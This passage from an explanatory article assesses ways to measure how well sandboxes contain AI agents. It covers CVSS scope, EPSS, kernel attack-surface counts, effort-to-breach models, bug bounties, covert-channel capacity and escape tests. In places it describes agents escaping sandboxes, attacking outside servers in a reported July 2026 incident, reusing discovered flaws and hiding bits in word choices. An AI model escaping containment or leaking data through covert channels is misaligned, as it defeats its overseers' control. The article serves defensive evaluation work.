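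How many points an escape adds depends on the other answers. It adds 1.0 to the local flaw. A network flaw that needs no privileges or user action, with the same high losses, goes from 9.8 to 10.0, because the cap absorbs most of the increase. If that network flaw requires an administrator's privileges, it goes from 7.2 to 9.1. These amounts look like by-products of the cap and the constants, since crossing a boundary is unlikely to matter nearly ten times as much when the network flaw requires those privileges as when it requires none.

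Version 4.0, released in 2023, replaces the Scope question with separate ratings for each affected system. FIRST's *Common Vulnerability Scoring System version 4.0 User Guide* (2023) explains that the analyst rates the three losses once for the *vulnerable system* and again for any *subsequent system*. In its example of a flaw in a virtual machine that exposes the host's files, the virtual machine is the vulnerable system and the host is the subsequent one. This improves on version 3.1, which recorded only the worse-hit side, because version 4.0 can show that a flaw does little damage inside a sandbox and a great deal outside it.

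The analyst still has to decide where the boundary is. Developers of the XWiki web platform faced this problem in a forum discussion titled *Subsequent system impact/changed scope in CVSS calculation for security advisories*. XWiki lets users with "programming right" do anything on the host, so one could argue that a flaw giving someone else that power crosses no boundary, although it arguably does for a user without the right.

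Some of FIRST's rulings would also surprise an operator of agent environments. If an attacker fills a shared disk, FIRST counts no effect on a subsequent system, because the attacker hasn't breached a security boundary. An operator whose agent stopped every other job on the host this way would probably call it a containment failure. FIRST also counts no such effect where a valid path across the boundary already exists. The agents in AISI's July 2026 incident had open internet access, so they needed no flaw in the sandbox to attack strangers, and CVSS would have had nothing to score.

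### The case against the formula

The best-known critics are five researchers at Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute. They published a white paper, *Towards Improving CVSS*, in 2018, and a shorter article followed, Spring, Hatleback and colleagues (2021), *Time to Change the CVSS?*

According to TechTarget's *CERT/CC's Art Manion says CVSS scoring needs to be replaced*, the researchers argued partly that too many organisations treat the base score as a measure of their own risk. FIRST agrees that they shouldn't. It defines the base score as severity, assuming a reasonable worst case, and tells users to add information about current threats and their own systems. The researchers also objected that CVSS ignores context and consequences for human life, for example in scoring a flaw in a medical device.

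They also object that the formula does arithmetic on categories that have only an order. "Local" is worse for an attacker than "adjacent network", but that order doesn't determine their values of 0.55 and 0.62. The numbers also fix trade-offs between unrelated questions. When Scope is unchanged, needing an ordinary account and needing somebody else to click on something each lower a multiplier from 0.85 to 0.62, so the formula treats them as equal obstacles. When Scope is changed, the formula treats the account as the smaller obstacle.

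This matters under the test of meaningfulness because FIRST could have given "local" any value between 0.2 and 0.62, such as 0.40, and kept the four attack vectors in the same order.

| Flaw | Score with local = 0.55 | Score with local = 0.40 |
|---|---|---|
| Local, low complexity, low privileges, no user action, high loss on all three | 7.8 | 7.3 |
| Network, low complexity, no privileges, no user action, high loss of availability only | 7.5 | 7.5 |

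The two flaws swap places in the ranking. A company that fixes the higher-scoring flaw first is relying on the gap between the value CVSS assigns to "local" and the values on either side of it, so that gap needs a justification.

FIRST justifies the CVSS formula on the grounds that its results look right. Its committee sorted a set of real flaws into severity levels by judgement, and mathematicians from Deloitte then adjusted the formula until it roughly reproduced those levels. They couldn't match every level, so FIRST accepts scores up to 0.5 points outside the intended band. Fitting a formula to judgements is a respectable method, and the constants don't need individual explanations if the scores are good. But FIRST didn't publish the data others would need to repeat the exercise.

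### Checking the formula against experts

In 2022, NIST published *Measuring the Common Vulnerability Scoring System Base Score Equation* (Mell, Spring and colleagues), which provides a check that others can repeat. Its second author, Jonathan Spring, also led the critique.

Twelve members of the CVSS committee, including Spring, compared the severity of 66 sets of answers that together cover 90% of the flaws scored in the NVD. A program showed each expert two sets at a time, and the expert rated the first as much less severe, less severe, equal, more severe or much more severe, based on personal opinion rather than existing scores. This took each expert 3.5 hours on average. A voting procedure then merged the twelve rankings, starting with the pairs on which the experts agreed most and dropping any later result that contradicted the order already set. It dropped 130 of 2,145 comparisons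 and produced a single ranking of 16 groups.

Mell and colleagues then looked for the scores closest to CVSS that fit the merged ranking perfectly. CVSS did well, even though nobody can explain its formula. Its scores were off by 0.13 points on average and by 0.40 at most, which is within the 0.5 points that FIRST allows itself. CVSS chose the right severity band for 65 of the 66 sets, and its score for the other was 0.2 points short of "high".

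This result is about order, though, and the 0.13 figure is not evidence that going from 5 to 6 is as big a step as going from 8 to 9. To build the comparison scores, the researchers took a middle value of the CVSS scores within each group and moved it only where the experts' ranking required. The spacing between groups therefore came mostly from CVSS itself. The experts' "much more severe" answers did force some minimum gaps, but a formula could have stretched one part of the scale, squeezed another, and still had a small error.

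The researchers agree with the critics that the arithmetic is invalid in most cases, and defend the scores only as a way to rank flaws. They say the formula can be an "opaque box" for that purpose, as long as somebody tests its output. That seems fair for the 66 sets they tested. The other 2,430 sets that produce a score above zero are rarer in practice, and nobody had formally tested the formula on them.

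The merged ranking also hides disagreement among the experts. On average, two experts' rankings differed on 22.5% of pairs of flaws, and on 14.4% they put the two flaws in opposite orders. One expert repeated the exercise, and the second ranking differed from the first on 27.9% of pairs. The benchmark is also the opinion of the people who maintain CVSS, so a close match shows that the formula captures their opinion but not whether attackers agree with them.

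### How version 4.0 builds its scores

In version 4.0, FIRST replaced the formula with scores based on expert comparisons. The new version allows about 15 million sets of answers, counting the optional questions about threats and the user's own systems. The committee sorted these into 270 groups and repeatedly asked experts which of two groups was more severe. It then ranked the groups with Elo, the method chess federations use to turn match results into player ratings.

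Elo points have a meaning that the old constants lacked. FIRST explains that a 100-point lead predicts how often an expert would call the higher group more severe. With the usual chess settings, this would be about 64% of the time. The Elo equation has the same form as the Rasch model, with severity in place of difficulty. If it fits the experts' answers, the points form an interval scale of expert opinion.

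The published scores don't keep that spacing. FIRST wanted the new bands to match the old ones, so it asked committee members to mark the boundaries between bands in the ranking. Five of the more than 30 members did so, and FIRST averaged their choices. The number of scores in each band was already fixed at 39 for "low", 30 for "medium", 20 for "high" and 11 for "critical". A clustering procedure fitted each band's groups into the available scores, keeping groups with similar Elo points together. A step of 0.1 can therefore represent a large difference in expert opinion in one band and a small one in another. A final adjustment makes the score move slightly whenever an answer changes.

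This answers the complaint about arithmetic on categories fairly well. The order now comes from judgements about whole groups, and the remaining calculation is close to a lookup table. CERT/CC, the vulnerability coordination centre where several of the critics worked, implements the main step as a table that turns six intermediate results into a severity rating. FIRST has also published how it built the scores, as the critics had asked. However, averages of CVSS scores still have no clear meaning, nor do claims that one vulnerability is "twice as severe" as another.

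Elo also always produces a complete ranking, even when preferences contradict each other. If experts preferred X to Y, Y to Z and Z to X, it would give the three similar points, and the scores would not show the contradiction. FIRST acknowledges that some experts disagreed with the order of groups with nearly equal points. It calls the overall ranking stable, which is reassuring about the method. However, the user guide describes turning opinions into scores without comparing those scores with what attackers did.

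### When two people score the same flaw

All of this assumes the eight answers are right. In *Shedding Light on CVSS Scoring Inconsistencies* (2024), Wunder, Kurtz and colleagues had 196 CVSS users each score four flaws from a set of eight.

Scope did worst. For each of the five flaws examined for Scope, about 60% of participants answered "unchanged" and 40% "changed". FIRST's own examples give "changed" as the right answer for two of the flaws and "unchanged" for three, so the participants' answers had little to do with the flaw being scored. One participant wrote of Scope, "If you ask 10 people for their opinion you get 10 coin tosses". Agreement on the five flaws was between 0.04 and 0.08, on a scale where 1 is complete agreement and 0 is what chance would produce.

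A wrong answer about Scope can change a flaw's severity rating. One of the flaws let an attacker with administrator credentials tamper with a database behind a Cisco product. The NVD scored it 7.2 with Scope unchanged. Switching only Scope to "changed" raises the score to 9.1, which moves the flaw from "high" to "critical".

Participants did somewhat better on other questions. About 70% correctly chose "network" for a flaw in Google Chrome, and about 60% correctly chose "local" for a similar one in Adobe Acrobat. Nine months later, 59 of the participants rescored two of the flaws they had scored before, without new information, and 68% of them put at least one in a different severity band. For individual flaws, the share ranged from about 35% to 55%.

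These figures probably overstate the problem in everyday work. The researchers picked questions and flaws that experienced users called troublesome. One of each person's four items was a missing precaution, which some participants didn't consider a vulnerability. The descriptions were short, and more than half of the participants said colleagues always or often review their scores. Still, most participants said they often rate flaws of these kinds, and years of experience with CVSS made no measurable difference. People who consulted FIRST's documents while scoring did better, but about 30% had never read them.

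Wunder and colleagues also found that three quarters of participants called CVSS useful, even though an overwhelming majority agreed that scores depend on who calculates them. One participant liked CVSS "for the questions it asks" but disliked the scoring. Of all 196 participants, 59% used CVSS to set priorities and 56% in risk assessments, where a wrong score does damage.

### Do high scores predict attacks?

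Even if raters agreed perfectly on CVSS scores, the scores might have nothing to do with what attackers do. In *Comparing Vulnerability Severity and Exploits Using Case-Control Studies* (2014), Luca Allodi and Fabio Massacci tested whether high scores are associated with exploitation. Medical researchers use the case-control design to find out whether smoking causes cancer, by comparing smoking rates among people with the disease and similar people without it. Allodi and Massacci compared vulnerabilities that had been exploited, according to the security company Symantec's data on real attacks, with similar ones that hadn't, and looked at how many in each group had a high CVSS score.

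Allodi and Massacci concluded that fixing a flaw just because it has a high CVSS score is equivalent to picking flaws at random. Published, working attack code was a much better guide, and an exploit for sale on the black market was better still. The study covered version 2 of CVSS and only attacks that Symantec could see. It also tested a use of the base score that FIRST says the score isn't meant for, but the test was fair because so many organisations use it that way.

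The *Exploit Prediction Scoring System* (EPSS), which FIRST also hosts, is a statistical model that directly estimates the probability that somebody will try to exploit a given flaw in the next 30 days. It is trained on attack attempts recorded by security companies, and it updates its estimates daily. Its inputs have included the answers to the CVSS questions and whether attack code is public. The fourth version came out in March 2025.

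EPSS's maintainers compared two repair policies for 1 October 2023. The comparison covered 139,473 flaws, and attackers tried to exploit 3,852 of them in the following 30 days.

| Policy | Share of all flaws to fix | Share of exploited flaws caught | Share of fixed flaws that were exploited |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fix every flaw with a CVSS score of 7 or more | 57.4% | 82.2% | 4.0% |
| Fix every flaw with an EPSS probability of 10% or more | 2.7% | 63.2% | 65.2% |

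Fixing 57.4% of the flaws at random would catch about 57.4% of the exploited ones, so the CVSS policy beat chance here, but not by much given the amount of work. The EPSS policy missed more than a third of the exploited flaws but required about one twentieth as many repairs.

The comparison shows that EPSS ranks flaws well, but it is weaker evidence that the probabilities are accurate. Accurate probabilities would mean that about one in ten of the flaws rated at 10% are attacked, for example. The data also come from particular sensors, so EPSS predicts attacks that somebody would notice. Both the model and any test of it are likely to miss quiet attacks on a few chosen victims. EPSS predicts whether someone will attempt an attack somewhere in the world, but doesn't estimate whether an attempt on a particular system would succeed.

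In May 2025, Peter Mell and Jonathan Spring proposed a companion measure in a NIST paper, *Likely Exploited Vulnerabilities*, or LEV. It estimates the probability that attackers have already exploited a flaw at some time in the past. Leaving out a correction for incomplete periods, the calculation takes the EPSS probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on for successive 30-day periods and combines them:

LEV = 1 − (1 − p₁) × (1 − p₂) × … × (1 − pₙ)

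A flaw that EPSS has rated at 5% for twelve periods in a row gets a LEV score of 1 − 0.95¹² = 0.46. This calculation assumes the periods are independent, the same assumption that caused trouble with stacked layers. Suppose that 5% of such flaws are attacked in every period and the other 95% never are. EPSS's rating would be correct each time, but after twelve periods attackers would have exploited only 5% of the flaws, not 46%. Real flaws are unlikely to divide that sharply, and the size of LEV's error in practice remains unclear. When NIST published the proposal, it said the margin of error was unknown and asked companies with attack data to help measure it.

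LEV may still help judge whether official lists of exploited flaws are roughly complete. LEV and EPSS are better founded than a severity score because data could show that they are wrong, and by how much.

### What transfers to agent environments

The questions in CVSS have held up better than the formula that turns the answers into a score. Users value the questions, the answers have proved useful as inputs to EPSS, and version 4.0 kept most of the questions while replacing the formula. This supports publishing an environment's full profile, as *The Agent Sandbox Taxonomy* does. The history of CVSS scores is also directly relevant to OWASP's AIVSS, a scoring system for AI agents that builds on them.

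People who rate containment may have the same trouble that analysts had with Scope, because their central question is also whether something crosses a boundary. If experienced analysts split 60 to 40 on that question for common web flaws, they will probably also disagree about a shared folder or a search tool that runs outside the sandbox. Writing down the boundary before scoring should help. So should having several raters score the same environments, then score them again some months later, which takes little effort. Raters should agree easily on which technology an environment uses, but less easily on whether an agent could reverse a limit.

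Expert comparisons could also replace invented points when scoring environments. The taxonomy's seven layers allow 78,125 profiles, far fewer than the 15 million sets of answers that FIRST grouped. The experts would need the option to answer "it depends on the agent", because many pairs of environments have no fixed order. The result would be a ranking of opinions, with less evidence to correct them than there is for vulnerabilities.

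Several features of CVSS don't carry over to agent sandboxes. FIRST tells analysts to assume that the attacker has already found the flaw, but an agent in a fully updated sandbox has to find one first, which may take most of its effort. CVSS can't score a sandbox that has no known flaws, even though the sandbox may well have undiscovered ones. CVSS also records very little about effort. "High" attack complexity means that the attacker needs some measurable extra effort, but FIRST explicitly leaves open how much, so an attack that takes an extra hour can get the same rating as one that takes an extra year.

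The base score also leaves out most of the configuration, which is much of what a rating of an agent environment is supposed to describe. A kernel flaw has the same base score whether a sandbox blocks the vulnerable system call or passes it to the host. CVSS has optional questions for local conditions, but only 55% of participants in the study by Wunder and colleagues used any of the optional scores at work.

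CVSS has a rule for attacks that use several flaws in sequence, which matters for agents. FIRST lets analysts score the chain by combining the easiest conditions for starting the attack with the worst losses at the end. The rule relies only on the order of the categories, since it picks the more severe answer to each question. But the score doesn't account for the attacker also needing the second flaw, so it can't show how much a second layer of isolation helps.

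EPSS would be the most useful score to adapt for agent environments, and the hardest. The adapted score would estimate the probability that a given agent escapes from a given configuration within a stated time. EPSS can draw on well over 100,000 flaws and thousands of recorded attacks, all described in a common format. The taxonomy covers only 26 products, which users configure in different ways, and there is no comparable public record of escape attempts by agents.

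## Can containment be measured in code, time, money or bits?

CVSS scores have no unit, so it is unclear what quantity a score of 7.8 represents. Lines of code, hours, dollars and bits are all units on ratio scales. But a sound unit guarantees only that the number measures something. Twice as many lines of code could go with twice the risk of escape, the same risk or a lower one, and only evidence about escapes can show which.

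### Attack surface

The *attack surface* of a system is everything an outsider can use to send data into it or get data out. For a sandbox, the outsider is the agent, and the surface that matters is whatever the host exposes to the agent.

Manadhata and Wing (2011), in *An Attack Surface Metric*, turned this idea into a calculation. They list the functions that outsiders can call, the channels they can connect to (such as network sockets), and the data that both outsiders and the system use (such as files). They give each item a ratio of damage potential to effort. Damage potential depends mainly on the privileges involved, and effort on the access rights an attacker needs first. A function that runs with an administrator's privileges and answers calls from anyone therefore has a high ratio. The analyst adds up the ratios separately for functions, channels and data to get three totals. Unlike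 CVSS, the method doesn't require a known flaw, so it can rate a sandbox in which nobody has found one.

The ratios are the weak part, for the same reason as the constants in CVSS. Privileges and access rights can only be ranked, so the analyst has to pick the numbers. Suppose administrator privileges count as 5 and ordinary ones as 3. A sandbox that exposes one function with administrator privileges then has a smaller surface than one that exposes two equally accessible functions with ordinary privileges, 5 against 6. If administrator privileges count as 10 instead, the first sandbox has the larger surface, 10 against 6. Even with the numbers fixed, Manadhata and Wing got only a partial order when they compared two open-source e-mail servers, because neither server had the lower total in all three categories.

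### How much of the host's kernel runs

Counting lines of code needs no such weights. Hansen Partnership's *Measuring the Horizontal Attack Profile of Nabla Containers*, a 2018 blog post by the kernel developer James Bottomley, starts from the complaint that people argued about containers and hypervisors by how secure each one felt. Bottomley proposed multiplying two numbers:

horizontal attack profile = flaws per line of kernel code × lines of host-kernel code that run

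He assumed that flaws are spread evenly through the kernel, so the first number is the same for every sandbox and only the second affects a comparison. To measure the second, his team ran a database and two web servers in each kind of sandbox, waited until no new kernel code seemed to be running, and listed the functions in use with the kernel's own tracing tool. They counted every line of each function, including lines that had not run.

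Docker containers came out only slightly worse than Kata's virtual machines. gVisor did no better than Docker, and much worse on one test. Nabla, a container system from Bottomley's team, ran about half as much host code as Kata, and he concluded that it was "2x more secure". The ratio of the line counts is meaningful, but calling it a ratio of security depends on the assumption about flaws, and on the further assumption that a database server uses the kernel the way an attacker would.

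In *Blending Containers and Virtual Machines*, Anjali, Caraza-Harter and Swift (2020) counted the individual lines of kernel code that ran, rather than whole functions. They ran four simple workloads (processor, network, memory and file writing) for ten minutes each and subtracted the lines that an idle machine also runs. The kernel had 806,318 lines in total.

| Platform | System calls it may make to the host, out of about 350 | Host-kernel lines run | Share of kernel |
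|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary process | All | 63,163 | 7.8% |
| Firecracker | 36 | 77,392 | 9.6% |
| Linux container | All but 44 | 90,595 | 11.2% |
| gVisor | 53, or 68 with the host's networking | 91,161 | 11.3% |

Stronger isolation did not always reduce the amount of host kernel code that ran. An ordinary process with no isolation ran the least. Firecracker ran more than that but, as expected, less than a container. gVisor ran slightly more than containers, although it is meant to isolate programs better by putting a second kernel between them and the host's.

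Much of the result arises because the kernel itself provides isolation. Containers need kernel code that joins virtual networks and layers file systems, and Firecracker needs the kernel's support for virtual machines. Much of the extra code is additional checks in functions that an ordinary process also runs. The count also includes each line only once, however often it runs. In the memory test, a central kernel function added the same lines to the totals for gVisor and a container, although it ran 5,382 times under gVisor and more than a million times in the container. It ran less often under gVisor because gVisor requests memory from the host in 16-megabyte chunks and divides them up itself.

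A more serious problem is that these counts describe well-behaved programs. Robert O'Callahan, a programmer commenting on Bottomley's post, pointed out that the kernel code that matters is the code a compromised container *could* run. Bottomley had already granted that a malicious program could "explode this result" by making unusual system calls. He replied that a filter fitted tightly to the program would block those calls and hold the container to roughly what he had measured. That is fair for a database server, whose needs are known in advance, but it works badly for a coding agent, which writes new programs as it goes, so nobody can list the system calls it will need.

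Ranking the platforms by permitted system calls gives the expected order: Firecracker, gVisor, containers, ordinary processes. However, Anjali and colleagues warn that a narrower interface doesn't necessarily improve security, because one permitted call can reach a lot of flawed code. They say their own line counts provide only a hint.

Measuring containment by code also requires deciding whose code to count. In a talk that LWN reported, Bottomley said that cloud companies like virtual machines partly because the customer becomes responsible for the kernel inside. An operator confining an agent can ignore that kernel for a different reason. It is inside the containment boundary, so the agent gains little by taking it over.

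### Where the flaws are

Bottomley assumed that flaws are evenly spread, but an earlier test had contradicted this. In *Lock-in-Pop*, Li, Dolan-Gavitt and colleagues (2017) suspected that code popular programs run every day has fewer flaws, because people notice and fix them. Two students spent a total of 20 hours using programs from the 50 most popular packages of Debian, a version of Linux, and also did their everyday computing on a monitored machine for a week. Their activity ran 12.4% of the kernel's code. The researchers then located 40 severe kernel flaws by checking which lines the fixes had changed.

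If the 40 flaws had been spread evenly across the lines of code, about five would have been in the popular code, but one was. Flaws were about 5.5 times rarer per line there than elsewhere, although the true factor could be anything from about 2 to 500 because the popular code had only one flaw. A split this uneven would occur by chance only about 0.15% of the time.

This undermines the kernel-code studies, because ordinary workloads probably run mostly popular code, so the studies counted some of the safest lines in the kernel. An agent trying to escape would do better to target less popular code. A sandbox that ran a lot of popular code and blocked everything else would get a bad count but might contain an agent rather well.

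Li and colleagues built a prototype, Lind, on this principle and checked how many of 35 known kernel flaws they could trigger from inside different systems. Cappos reports in *Lind* that they triggered 12 from LXC containers, 8 from Docker, 8 from Graphene (software that recreates much of an operating system for each program) and 1 from Lind. Counting reachable flaws is probably the best of the code measures, since it makes no assumption about how flaws are spread through the code. But Lind's designers ran this comparison themselves, and they left out virtual machines. The method also counts only known flaws, and once the host is fully patched, the count is zero for every product.

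### Effort to breach

Engineers measure a machine's reliability by recording how long it runs before it fails. In *Towards Operational Measures of Computer Security* (1993), Littlewood, Brocklehurst and colleagues proposed treating security breaches the same way. They were dissatisfied with the security levels in the Orange Book, the US government's standard for evaluating computer systems. Those levels recorded which safeguards the designers had included, but did not show that a system at a higher level would resist attack better. The same criticism applies to isolation ratings.

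Time can't simply carry over from reliability, because a system that nobody attacks may last for ever. Littlewood and colleagues replaced it with the *effort* an attacker spends, including money, hours, skill, and anything learned by practising on another system. If E is the effort needed for the next breach, the security function is

R(x) = P(E > x),

the probability that the system withstands an attack costing x. In the simplest case every further unit of effort has the same small chance of success, λ, whatever has gone before. Then

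R(x) = exp(−λx), and the mean effort to breach is 1/λ.

If a sandbox withstood attack for 100 hours on average, it would survive a 10-hour attack 90% of the time and a 100-hour attack 37% of the time. Such a figure would be close to ideal for containment because it has a unit and a stated adversary, and an operator could compare it with how long an agent will run.

The assumption of a constant chance is doubtful, however. In one of the paper's own examples, an attacker tries passwords at random without repeating any. With 1,000 possible passwords, the first guess has a 1-in-1,000 chance. After 900 failures, the next has a 1-in-100 chance, so the attacker has made progress without a breach. Other attackers run out of ideas, and their chances fall. Some invent attacks that neither they nor the system's owner had imagined at the start, which has no close parallel in reliability.

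Some of the same researchers then planned a pilot experiment to collect data, described in *Data Collection for Security Fault Forecasting* (Olovsson, Jonsson and colleagues, 1993). They planned to have 10 to 15 students attack a working system of 22 Sun workstations and a shared file server. The students were final-year engineers who used computers as a hobby, and each had an ordinary account. Other people kept using the machines, and the usual administrator looked after them. One aim was to find out how to combine education, skill, time and money into a single number for effort. The researchers partly avoided that problem by choosing attackers of similar ability.

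*A quantitative model of the security intrusion process based on attacker behavior* (Jonsson and Olovsson, 1997) uses data from intrusion experiments to divide an attack into three phases. Attackers first learn about the system and seldom succeed. They then try standard attacks, which succeed much more often. Once they run out of standard attacks, they have to invent new ones, and success becomes rare again. During the standard phase, the times between breaches were exponentially distributed, as they would be if the chance of a breach stayed constant over time. This is one piece of evidence for the analogy between security and reliability.

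The assumption of a constant chance of breach held up only for standard attacks, which a well-maintained sandbox should already block. That leaves an agent learning or innovating, and the assumption has no support in either phase. Littlewood and colleagues had advised starting with systems of modest security, because only those are breached often enough to study.

Effort is much easier to define for AI agents than it was for the students in the 1993 experiment, because copies of the same model start with the same skills and a log can record every command. However, a measurement made with one model applies only to that model.

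### Why working time suits safes

Safe makers have rated their products by time for decades. ULSE's *Standard for Burglary-Resistant Safes* (2011), from an American standards body, sorts safes into classes such as TL-15 and TL-30, where TL stands for tools and the number for minutes. According to American Security Safes' *A TL Rated Safe Guide*, two testers get 30 minutes of net working time to get into a TL-30 safe. They may use all the tools allowed in the 15-minute test, plus power saws and abrasive cutting wheels. According to Dean Safe, a retailer, the clock runs only while testers are using a tool on the safe and stops while they change a broken drill bit.

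These ratings work because it is clear what the minutes refer to. ASTM's *Standard Test Method for Timed Evaluation of Forced-Entry-Resistant Systems* (2021), a related standard for buildings, says that success within a given time depends on the threat, defined by the tools, the number of attackers and the sophistication of the attack. A safe's class specifies much of this threat. The standards also state what the minutes don't cover. Lasting Safe quotes a vault-door standard, with classes from 15 minutes to two hours, that excludes explosives and the thermal lance, a burning metal rod that cuts through steel.

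Even so, the classes form only a partial order. Testers attack a TL-30 safe at the door and front face, but a TL-15X6 safe on all six sides. The TL-30 rating is evidence that a safe lasts longer against attack from the front, while the TL-15X6 rating is evidence that none of its sides is much weaker than the rest. The ratings also don't establish that a TL-30 safe is exactly twice as strong as a TL-15, because the longer test also allows more powerful tools.

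Minutes are still useful to a shop owner, who can compare them with how long the police or a guard will take to arrive. An operator could use containment time the same way if somebody were watching the agent. A sandbox that usually holds for an hour is much more useful to a team that notices an attack within five minutes and can switch the machine off than to a team that reads the logs after the weekend.

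The comparison with safes stops holding after the first success. Burglars who have cut open one safe have to do nearly all of the cutting again on the next, whereas a software flaw may take 200 hours to find and a minute to use. If the same flaw works on 1,000 sandboxes, getting out of all of them takes about 217 hours, or 13 minutes each. A rating of 200 hours is therefore accurate for the first sandbox but very misleading for the rest. Littlewood and colleagues expected breaches to come in clusters for this reason. Safe ratings also go out of date slowly because drills improve slowly, whereas a sandbox's rating can be out of date as soon as somebody publishes a flaw.

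### The price of an escape

Money might combine skill, time and equipment into one unit, because people sell all three. *Quantitatively Differentiating System Security* (Stuart Schechter, 2002) defines a system's strength by its *cost to break* and proposes using a market for flaws to find that cost. If a company offers $50,000 for a new flaw and someone promptly supplies one, finding it probably cost that person less than $50,000. If an offer of $100,000 goes unclaimed for a year, the cost is probably higher than that, provided skilled people knew about the offer and thought it worth trying. With enough offers, the two bounds could be quite close.

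Companies now make such offers for escapes from virtual machines. Google (2024) announced rewards for attacks on KVM, the hypervisor that is built into the Linux kernel and that Firecracker uses. At its launch, the programme, kvmCTF, offered $250,000 for a full escape, $100,000 for writing to any location in the host's memory, $20,000 for putting the host out of service, and $10,000 for the mildest kind of memory reading. According to Techzine, participants book time on a virtual machine that Google provides and try to attack its host using unreported flaws.

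Google runs a separate programme, kernelCTF, for flaws in the Linux kernel itself, which are the usual threat to a container. Its base reward is $21,337, with $10,000 more if the attack works in at least 90% of runs. The two programmes' rewards can't be used to compare the strength of virtual machines and containers, even though a full escape in kvmCTF earns about twelve times the kernelCTF base reward. Google also pays for some kernel flaws that are already public, which should be easier to exploit than unreported ones, and a submission can earn more than the base reward. More importantly, Google says that the severity of an attack determines the kvmCTF reward. The 25-to-1 ratio between the rewards for a full escape and the mildest memory read therefore reflects what each is worth to Google, and the ratio of their difficulty could be quite different.

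A bounty offer becomes evidence of difficulty only once people have responded to it or failed to, and even then only for the configuration it covers. An exploit that breaks Google's virtual machine may not work on a rival hypervisor, and a person who can't break Google's may still know an easy way out of a badly configured one. People may also hold out for a higher price from criminals or governments.

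Dollars suit agents better in one respect. A human attacker may give up when an attack costs more than it could earn, and an agent may not care, but the operator knows exactly how much computing the agent has been able to buy. Suppose the effort to escape from some sandbox is exponential with a mean of $50,000, and each run has a budget of $500. Then the chance of escape in one run is

1 − exp(−500 / 50,000) ≈ 1%.

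A thousand such runs would produce about ten escapes if every run started fresh. There could be far more if agents could leave notes for one another or reuse a flaw that one of them found. The mean is the hard part to obtain, and it would fall whenever models became cheaper to run, even if the sandbox stayed the same.

### Leakage in bits

In *A Note on the Confinement Problem* (1973), Butler Lampson asked how to stop a program from leaking the information its user gives it. A program that calculates someone's taxes, for example, shouldn't be able to report their income to the program's author. Lampson saw that blocking files and messages would not be enough, because the program could hide the information in something it is supposed to send, such as its bill. It could also use what Lampson called a *covert channel*, something never meant to carry information, such as how heavily the program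 loads the computer.

Engineers measure a covert channel by its *capacity*, the highest rate, in bits per second, at which it can reliably carry information to a receiver. The Orange Book's 1985 guidelines considered channels below 1 bit per second acceptable in most settings and called anything above 100 bits per second high, partly because many older computer terminals ran at about that speed. The Orange Book also recommended that operators of the more secure systems be able to log the use of channels that might exceed one bit in ten seconds.

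The same capacity can be alarming or harmless, depending on the size of the secret. At 1 bit per second, a 256-bit encryption key leaks in just over 4 minutes, while a one-terabyte file (8 trillion bits), such as the weights of a very large AI model, would take about 250,000 years.

| Capacity | 256-bit key | One-terabyte file |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 bits per second | 42 minutes 40 seconds | 2.5 million years |
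| 1 bit per second | 4 minutes 16 seconds | 250,000 years |
| 100 bits per second | 2.6 seconds | 2,500 years |

An operator who cares about large files could accept the old limit of 1 bit per second, but not one who has left a 256-bit key in the environment, since 14 such keys could leak in an hour. Adding random noise gives only limited protection. If noise flips 11% of the bits sent at that rate, the capacity falls to half a bit per second, and the key still leaks in about eight and a half minutes.

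There is also more than one way to count the bits. Claude Shannon's information theory measures how much an observation reduces uncertainty on average. In *On the Foundations of Quantitative Information Flow* (2009), Geoffrey Smith argued that this average can hide the danger that matters, which is somebody guessing the secret. He suggested measuring instead how much the observation improves the chance of guessing it in one try:

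leakage = log₂ (chance of guessing after ÷ chance of guessing before)

His main example compares two programs. With a random 256-bit key, it works out as follows.

| | Program A | Program B |
|---|---|---|
| Output | The whole key if its last three bits are zero, otherwise just the number 1 | Always the last 33 bits of the key |
| Shannon's leakage | 32.2 bits | 33 bits |
| Chance of then guessing the key in one try | 1 in 8 | 1 in 2²²³ |
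| Smith's leakage | 253 bits | 33 bits |

Program B leaks slightly more than program A by Shannon's measure. But B leaves 223 bits unknown, so the key is still safe, while A reveals the whole key one time in eight. Smith's measure ranks A as the leakier program, which is the ranking anyone protecting a key would want. It doesn't suit every purpose either, because some attackers get a million guesses and others want only part of the secret. So measuring leakage in bits still requires choosing which quantity to count, and that choice reverses the ranking of these two programs.

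Bits are probably the most rigorous of these measures when the channel and the secret are both known. That condition is hard to meet with agents, which must send some output to be useful. A long report contains hundreds of choices between equally good words, each of which could carry a bit. The agents in AISI's July 2026 incident had a full internet connection, so the capacity of any covert channel hardly mattered. Bits also measure only leaked information, so they can miss other harms, such as an agent deleting the host's files or attacking a stranger's server.

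### Checking measures against outcomes

In *Quantified Security is a Weak Hypothesis* (2009), Vilhelm Verendel reviewed attempts from 1981 to 2008 to quantify security. He found that researchers had rarely tested their methods against data from systems in use or against each other's methods. Many had taken assumptions from economics or reliability theory with little evidence that these held for security. He left open whether security can be quantified, arguing that too few people had checked.

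His complaint fits Bottomley's count, published nine years later, whose conclusion depended on one untested assumption. It is a little unfair to Jonsson and Olovsson, who did test an assumption from reliability theory, though on a small scale.

*Quantifying Cyber Risk* (2021), by Daniel Woods and Rainer Böhme, draws on another decade of studies and reports more encouraging findings. Once researchers account for the threat and for how exposed an organisation is, its level of security helps to explain how often attackers succeed. The link is clearest in studies that combine several indicators of security instead of relying on one. Simple checks can miss it because, in raw data, organisations that spend more on security or install more updates can be compromised more often. A likely reason is that organisations with more to lose attract more attacks and also spend more on defence.

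That answers part of Verendel's objection, since differences in security do show up in outcomes when studied properly. But it doesn't validate any of the measures described here, because Woods and Böhme reviewed evidence about organisations. A measure that explains differences across thousands of companies may still be badly wrong about a particular sandbox.

The same distortion would almost certainly affect records of agents escaping. Suppose a laboratory keeps its strongest sandboxes for its most dangerous tests. Out of 1,000 runs in strong sandboxes, 900 involve a capable agent told to escape, and 18 of those succeed. Out of 1,000 runs in weak sandboxes, only 100 involve such an agent, and 10 succeed. The other runs are routine, and nothing escapes. The strong sandboxes look worse overall, with escapes in 1.8% of runs compared with 1% for the weak ones. But the capable agent escaped in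 only 2% of its runs in strong sandboxes, compared with 10% in weak ones. An analyst given only the sandbox type and the number of escapes would recommend the weak sandboxes, even if their code, holding time or price had been measured carefully.

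## What do escape tests with AI agents measure?

In an escape test, the tester puts an agent in an environment, tells it to get out, and records the share of tries that succeed within a set budget, called the *escape rate*. Unlike lines of code or bounty prices, the escape rate measures how often the event that containment is supposed to prevent happens. The test also avoids the distortion that affects records of past escapes, because the tester decides which agent faces which environment.

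### Four conditions on one number

An escape rate estimates a conditional probability:

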